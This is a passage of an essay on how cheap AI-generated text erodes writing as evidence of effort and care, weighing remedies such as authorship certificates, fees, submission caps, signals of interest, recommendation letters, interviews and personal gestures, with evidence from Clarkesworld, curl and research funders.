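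Readers of factual writing respond differently again. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), disclosing whether a person or an LLM had written a research summary raised trust in it in both cases. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy arguments shown to 1,601 Americans were about equally persuasive with an AI label, a human label or no label. So a certificate seems most likely to help where readers care about the effort or the person behind the words and have a reason to doubt that a person wrote them.

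### What happens to unmarked work

One author asked Friedman whether shoppers who see the Guild's mark on some books will conclude that AI wrote all the others. The answer depends on how many human authors use the mark. Suppose AI wrote 100 of the 1,000 books in a shop and nobody certifies a book falsely. If 5% of the human authors use the mark, 855 human books and 100 machine-written ones remain unmarked. The chance that AI wrote an unmarked book then rises only from 10% to 10.5%. If 90% use it, only 90 human books remain unmarked, and the chance is 53%. Human authors without the mark would then have to adopt it to avoid suspicion, even though nothing about their own work had changed.

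With 5,000 certified titles, the market is still much closer to the first case. Nobody has yet tested how human-made labels affect views of unlabelled writing, but there is evidence that people draw inferences from missing AI labels. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Germans a mixture of real and AI-generated images in the style of Instagram posts. Labelling some of the AI images reduced belief in those images by 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.06. Similarly, the lack of a human-made label could make a book seem less authentic. The effect on unlabelled images was small, but participants had seen at most three labels, and the absence of a familiar certificate might have a larger effect.

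*Is This Book AI-Generated?* points out that Amazon shoppers can doubt any book because they have no way to verify its origin. A certificate could relieve that doubt for the books that carry it, while reminding shoppers that the others might be machine written.

### Who bears the cost

Process records expose work that writers could always keep private. A complete edit history can include a cruel first draft of an apology and show the hours when the writer was awake. The developer of Writerslogic told Friedman's readers that the tool records typing patterns and stores only a hash of the content. This keeps the text private, but typing rhythm is personal too, and an employer or university that collected it could use it to monitor working hours.

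The tools also suit some ways of working better than others. Writers move between documents, record ideas on their phones and draft on paper, and a single program misses most of this. Trainer (2026), a lawyer who also writes novels, asks in *Novels, AI and "Evidence"* whether authors must now save every day's edits and their editors' notes. If a novelist writes in a notebook and then types up the pages, the work is all hers, but her keystrokes would look like those of somebody copying from a chatbot. Someone who dictates because of a disability may have no keystrokes to offer. Photographs of notebooks and recordings of dictation can help, but only if the writer kept them.

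As more people keep records, not having one becomes more suspicious, just as a book without a human-authorship mark does when most honest authors use one. The university ombudsman for England and Wales puts the burden of proof on the institution, which could protect students who have no edit history. Publishers don't have to meet that burden. Rasenberger opposes making authors use authorship-tracking tools, but writers may still need records if an agent is free to drop them over a doubt.

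People who openly use AI face a related problem. In a 2026 Fortune essay, a memoirist who discloses using Claude and keeps records of the process complains that the industry "judges the confession" instead of the book. Three judges for one prize read the finished memoir, including the disclosure, and gave it a medal. The essay cites Friedman's view that the industry should let writers choose their tools and judge only the result. That would spare novelists from keeping records and suit readers who just want a good book. But an employer reading a cover letter or a friend reading an apology wants to know what the writer could do, or cared enough to do, without the machine.

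## Putting a cost back

Drafts and certificates are meant to prove how somebody made a text. Another approach is to make people give something up again to send a text, as they did when every letter took time to write. That time showed ability or care, and it also limited how many letters arrived.

### When writing costs less than reading

A careful job letter might take two hours to write and three minutes to read. Employers could read every letter because the time it took to write one limited how many each applicant sent. If a chatbot drafts the letter in ten seconds, the reader spends 18 times as long on it as the sender did, and the sender, who doesn't lose that time, has no reason to care.

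Clarkesworld, the magazine that Neil Clarke edits, received roughly 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 that number had doubled, NPR reports, and Clarke temporarily stopped accepting stories. He told an interviewer in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023) that 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones had arrived by noon on February 20. The machine-written stories were worse than almost anything he had seen in 17 years. Most came from people following online advice about making quick money with ChatGPT.

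Willison reports in *A Concerning Trend* that Clarke's magazine paid 12 cents a word, so a 5,000-word story would earn $600. If generating and submitting a story takes 50 cents' worth of someone's time, submitting is worthwhile if the chance of acceptance is above 1 in 1,200. The actual chance was probably zero, but senders lost almost nothing by trying, while Clarke's staff had to open every file. Clarke estimates that his own workload has grown by about 30%.

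An editor can reject a terrible story quickly, but good submissions take longer, as the maintainers of curl have found. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices and other programs, and its small team depends on outsiders to report security flaws. During 2025, AI-generated reports of imaginary flaws overwhelmed the team. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that this problem had almost disappeared by spring 2026. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had returned to 15–16%, about the level before AI, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025, and for several days in October the team received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

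In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told a conference that each report takes hours or days to assess. If the average is four hours, ten reports a day would occupy five people full time. Filtering out reports that involve AI would not help, because all of the hundreds of recent reports involved it. Stenberg (2026) also argues, in *ignore the slop*, that ignoring a real flaw because AI found it would leave users in danger.

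Research funders face a similar increase. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increases ranged from 14% for a British fellowship to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The share of Marie Curie applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who analysed the funders' data, think AI played a significant part but say nobody can yet determine how much.

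Other causes certainly contribute. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that the European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its latest early-career grants, 60% more than a year earlier. But the ERC had just extended eligibility from seven years after the doctorate to ten. It also cut the number of grants from 421 to 373, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). There are now about 21 proposals for each grant, up from 11, and there would still be 18 without the cut.

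Some readers have responded by automating too. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI rejected half the applications to a British competition for cybersecurity research before any person saw them. After a backlash, the organisers promised to look at all of them again. Automated reading makes large numbers of applications manageable, but it gives applicants a reason to write whatever the software is likely to accept.

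### Fees and computing charges

The simplest remedy is to charge the sender. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a charge in computing time instead of money. Before sending an email, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle tied to that message, which would be moderately hard to solve but very easy for the recipient's computer to check. If solving the puzzle took ten seconds, somebody writing to a friend would barely notice, but a spammer could send only 8,640 messages a day from one machine.

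Spammers can get round proof-of-work puzzles by hijacking other people's computers. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated that puzzles hard enough to stop spammers who do this would also stop many legitimate senders. Puzzles are even less useful against the newer floods, in which each person sends dozens or hundreds of messages instead of millions. If each message required a ten-second puzzle, a job seeker sending 200 machine-written letters would need 33 minutes of computing, and could do something else while the computer worked.

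A money fee would deter more of them. At $3 a story, the speculator with the 50-cent story would need about a 1 in 170 chance of acceptance to break even. But a beginner who submits 40 stories before selling one would pay $120. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) reports that Clarke rejected the idea because it "sacrifices too many legit authors". The fee would be hardest on poorer writers and those in countries where $3 is a lot of money.

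Fees are also bad at showing care. In the first section's example, two people each owe a friend an apology, but one is indifferent. If the indifferent one is better paid, they can earn the fee in fewer hours, so replacing six hours of effort with a fee can mean that they apologise and the one who cares doesn't.

| Sender | Hourly pay | Value of forgiveness | Would spend six hours? | Would pay $150? |
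|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares | $12 | 10 hours, or $120 | Yes | No |
| Indifferent | $60 | 3 hours, or $180 | No | Yes |

If a fee is low enough for someone who cares to pay, someone who doesn't care will pay it too. Free time is also unevenly distributed (parents of small children have little, for example), but it varies less between people than money does.

A reader can also reduce the reward for sending. Curl used to pay for reports of genuine flaws. Before ending the payments, Stenberg made people declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a technology news site. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Curl stopped paying on 1 February 2026, and within weeks the invented reports had nearly vanished. Ending the payments probably helped, but AI tools were becoming much better at finding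 real flaws at the same time, which may also have contributed. Ending the payments did not reduce the total number of reports, since plenty of people will report a flaw for free.

### Caps and scarce signals

A cap limits volume without favouring the rich. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, found that AI tools had let some scientists submit more than 40 applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals* explains that since September 2025 NIH has accepted only six applications a year from each lead scientist. This stops the most extreme cases but can't reduce the total much, because few scientists had been submitting more than six. The cap doesn't affect a scientist who would have sent two anyway, so reviewers learn nothing new from receiving her proposal.

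In April 2026 the ERC (2026) announced a tighter limit, under which most unsuccessful applicants would have to wait a year longer before reapplying. Its panels worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but some now get more than 250, and a panel can usefully have only so many members. The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. One of their objections was that the rule would discourage bold ideas, because a scientist whose risky proposal failed would have to wait the extra year. Thirteen days after the announcement, the ERC dropped the change for all but one type of grant.

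Caps depend on knowing who is sending. NIH applicants apply under their own names through an employer, but someone who has been banned from reporting to curl, or who has used up an allowance, could return under another name. Enforcing a cap among strangers may therefore require the personhood credentials described in the previous section. Curl limits each contributor to two unfinished code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. A genuine newcomer may have to wait for a review before offering a third, but people can no longer take up all the reviewers' time by flooding the project with changes.

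A tight enough cap also lets a message show how much the sender wants something. New economists in the United States typically apply to dozens of employers, and each employer can interview only a small fraction of its applicants. A modest department does not want to waste an interview on a star candidate who will never come. Since 2006 the American Economic Association has let each candidate send a signal of interest to up to two employers. A signal is free and takes a minute to send, but a candidate who sends one to a college in Ohio has only one left for all the other employers.

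Suppose a candidate applies to 100 departments, ten of which really appeal to her, and she can send only two signals of interest. If she sends both to departments among those ten, each of the ten has a 20% chance of getting one, and the other 90 have no chance. If she could send 100 signals, she would send one to every department, and a signal would have a likelihood ratio of 1, giving a department no evidence of her interest. A signal is informative because she has only two, so it still works if a chatbot writes the accompanying note.

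Coles, Cawley and colleagues estimated in *The Job Market for New Economists* (2010) that a signal raised a candidate's chance of an interview by about 7 percentage points. Candidates choose where to send their signals, so some of that increase may reflect a good match that the department would have noticed anyway. An experiment on a Korean dating site, reported in Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle's *Propose with a Rose?* (2015), avoids this problem. Participants could attach a virtual rose to only a few of their requests for a date, in most cases two. A rose made the recipient about a fifth more likely to accept.

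These signals show interest but not ability, and using them well takes inside knowledge. A signal is wasted on a department that would never have considered the candidate, or on one that had already decided to interview her. A student whose supervisor knows the market will waste fewer signals than one who has to guess.

### Vouching

Judd Kessler, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues that recommendation letters will keep their value because it comes from the recommender's reputation and never depended on the effort of writing. Many recommenders use a template or let the candidate write the first draft, but they still put their reputation at risk. If a professor praises a weak student to a firm, the firm may ignore the professor's next ten letters.

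Whether this keeps recommenders honest depends on what they have to lose. If a professor gains 1 from placing a weak student and would lose 20 if the firm stopped trusting him, a false recommendation is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below 5%. A former boss who will never deal with that firm again would lose almost nothing, so the risk of discovery does little to keep his letter honest.

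Kessler's evidence comes from an experiment he ran with Sara Heller on young people from New York City's summer jobs programme. They randomly chose participants to be eligible for a recommendation letter, asked supervisors to rate those who deserved one, and turned the positive ratings into letters. Receiving a letter raised earnings by an estimated 4.9% over four years. In an earlier column for Wharton, Kessler reported that having access to a letter increased employment by 4.5% over the following year.

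The letters came from survey answers, so they must have worked without any effort in the prose, and similar letters drafted by AI would probably work too. The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim about reputation, because most of the employers had probably never heard of the supervisor and would have had little chance to punish a misleading letter. They may simply have valued the judgement of someone who had watched the applicant work and had little to gain by exaggerating.

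Vouching can also limit the number of submissions. Jones (2026) reports that since January 2026, arXiv, the largest server for preprints in physics and mathematics, has required first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. Previously an email address at a reputable institution was enough. An endorser who backs many junk papers risks embarrassment, but an independent researcher with a sound paper and no contacts in the field now has to find someone willing to take that risk.

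The main problem with vouching is that some people have nobody to vouch for them. The student in the first section wrote to a distant professor for that reason. Even people who have a recommendation may not use it. When Kessler invited some of the young New Yorkers to apply for a job with him, only 41% of those with a letter attached it.

Judging people by their record has a similar drawback. Rees and Wilsdon want funders to give less weight to written proposals and more to the applicant's team and earlier research, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to past reviews. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, ask how anyone can build that record in the first place. They cite a Dutch study of early-career scientists whose review scores fell just above or just below the line for a grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more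 than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. Rees and Wilsdon recognise the danger and suggest reserving some money for newcomers, but funders would still need a way to choose among people without a record.

### Speech, supervised writing and handwriting

An employer who doubts a letter can call its author. The bookkeeper who wrote about import taxes should be able to say what happens if a shipment of chairs arrives damaged. If 90% of people who understood their own letters could answer such a question, and 30% of those who didn't could, a good answer would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and a poor one a ratio of 1/7.

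There is fairly good evidence that interviews can reveal competence. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) found that structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same questions, predicted job performance better than any other common method. The average correlation was 0.42, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation in performance. Most of that research predates chatbots, and software can now listen to a video interview and show the candidate an answer to read out. Meeting in person makes this much harder.

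Interviews take up the employer's time as well as the applicant's. Interviewing all 63 applicants for an average coding job on Freelancer.com for 15 minutes each would take almost 16 hours, so employers still need some way to decide whom to call. A machine could conduct the first interview. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. Human recruiters made all the decisions, but they offered jobs to 12% more of the applicants interviewed by an AI than of those interviewed by a person, and those the AI interviewed were also more likely to be in the job a month later. A spoken interview can therefore take up the applicant's time without taking much of the employer's, but only as long as applicants cannot have a machine speak for them.

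Supervised writing suits a school better, because the class is already in the room. A supervised essay shows what a student can write in an hour without help, but not whether she can research a question for a month and change her mind. A school that wants to know both could keep the long essay and ask the student a few questions about it in person.

Handwriting alone proves less than supervision does. Anyone can copy out a chatbot's condolence note, and companies sell letters that a robot writes with a real pen. Copying by hand still takes a few minutes, so a handwritten note is slightly better evidence of care than a typed one. Handwritten exams also bring back an old unfairness, because markers tend to give the same essay a lower grade when the handwriting is worse.

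All three methods can misjudge people who have trouble with the performance itself. The accountant who learned English as an adult can't revise a spoken sentence the way she could revise her letter. A candidate who stammers may know the answer, and a dyslexic student may lose most of an hour to spelling. Extra time and a keyboard help, but if everyone else is writing by hand, classmates can tell from the keyboard that the student has a disability. Written questions with an hour to reply would be easier for some of these people, but a chatbot could answer the questions.

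Kessler recommends another kind of observable effort. He used to pick out motivated research assistants by their cover letters, but now nearly all applicants mention his papers. He told Gioino (2026), in *‘AI killed the cover letter’*, that he looks instead at whether students take his course or come to his office hours. An hour an applicant spends over coffee with one firm's staff cannot be spent with another's, so it works like one of the economists' two signals. His reasoning is sound, but he offers no measurements of how well this works. Meeting in person also favours applicants who live nearby, can afford the trip and find it easy to talk to strangers.

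### Care between people who know each other

The widow in the earlier example wants to know whether her husband's customer cared. Fees and quotas don't help her find out, but the customer has other ways to show that he did.

He could telephone. In *It's Surprisingly Nice to Hear You* (2021), Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley randomly assigned people to reconnect with an old friend by phone or by email. Those who called felt a stronger bond afterwards and, contrary to what people had expected, no more awkwardness than those who emailed. The stronger bond is a reason to call, but the experiment did not test whether the friends took the call as proof of effort.

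Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) found in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* that people judged an apology more sincere when making it had cost the offender something. This suggests that a visit should seem more sincere than a message, because it takes an afternoon and software can't make it for the visitor, though nobody seems to have compared visits with machine-written notes directly.

He could also mention the shopkeeper's hunt for the discontinued hinge. Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017), in *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, found that people liked a conversation partner more if the partner asked follow-up questions, which depend on having listened to the last answer. It seems reasonable to expect a similar effect from a letter that mentions something only its writer would remember, though this evidence is indirect. A chatbot with access to years of old messages could also find such details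 by itself, so a memory that neither person ever typed is safer to use.

The advice to write promptly has the least research behind it. Templeton and colleagues (2022) found that people feel more connected when they answer each other faster, but the study measured pauses of a fraction of a second in live conversation. A note that arrives the day after a funeral may mean that the sender dropped other things to write it, or that a chatbot made it easy to write at once. Writing again three months later, when most people have stopped, seems less likely to give a false impression of effort by accident, but that too is only advice.

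Fear of writing badly is a poor reason to have a chatbot write the whole message. In an earlier study, *Undervaluing Gratitude* (2018), Kumar and Epley asked people to send letters of thanks. The writers worried about finding the right words and underestimated how pleased the recipients would be, while the recipients cared more about the letter's warmth. Unlike the customer, those recipients had not just lost a husband, but the finding suggests that two clumsy lines about the hinge would have served her better than the chatbot's page.

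Friends often know better than employers or editors how hard a gesture is for the person making it. If the customer is housebound, the widow won't blame him for not visiting. If she knows he finds writing painful, she may value a short note from him more than a long one from a fluent writer, and may not mind that he had help with the spelling.
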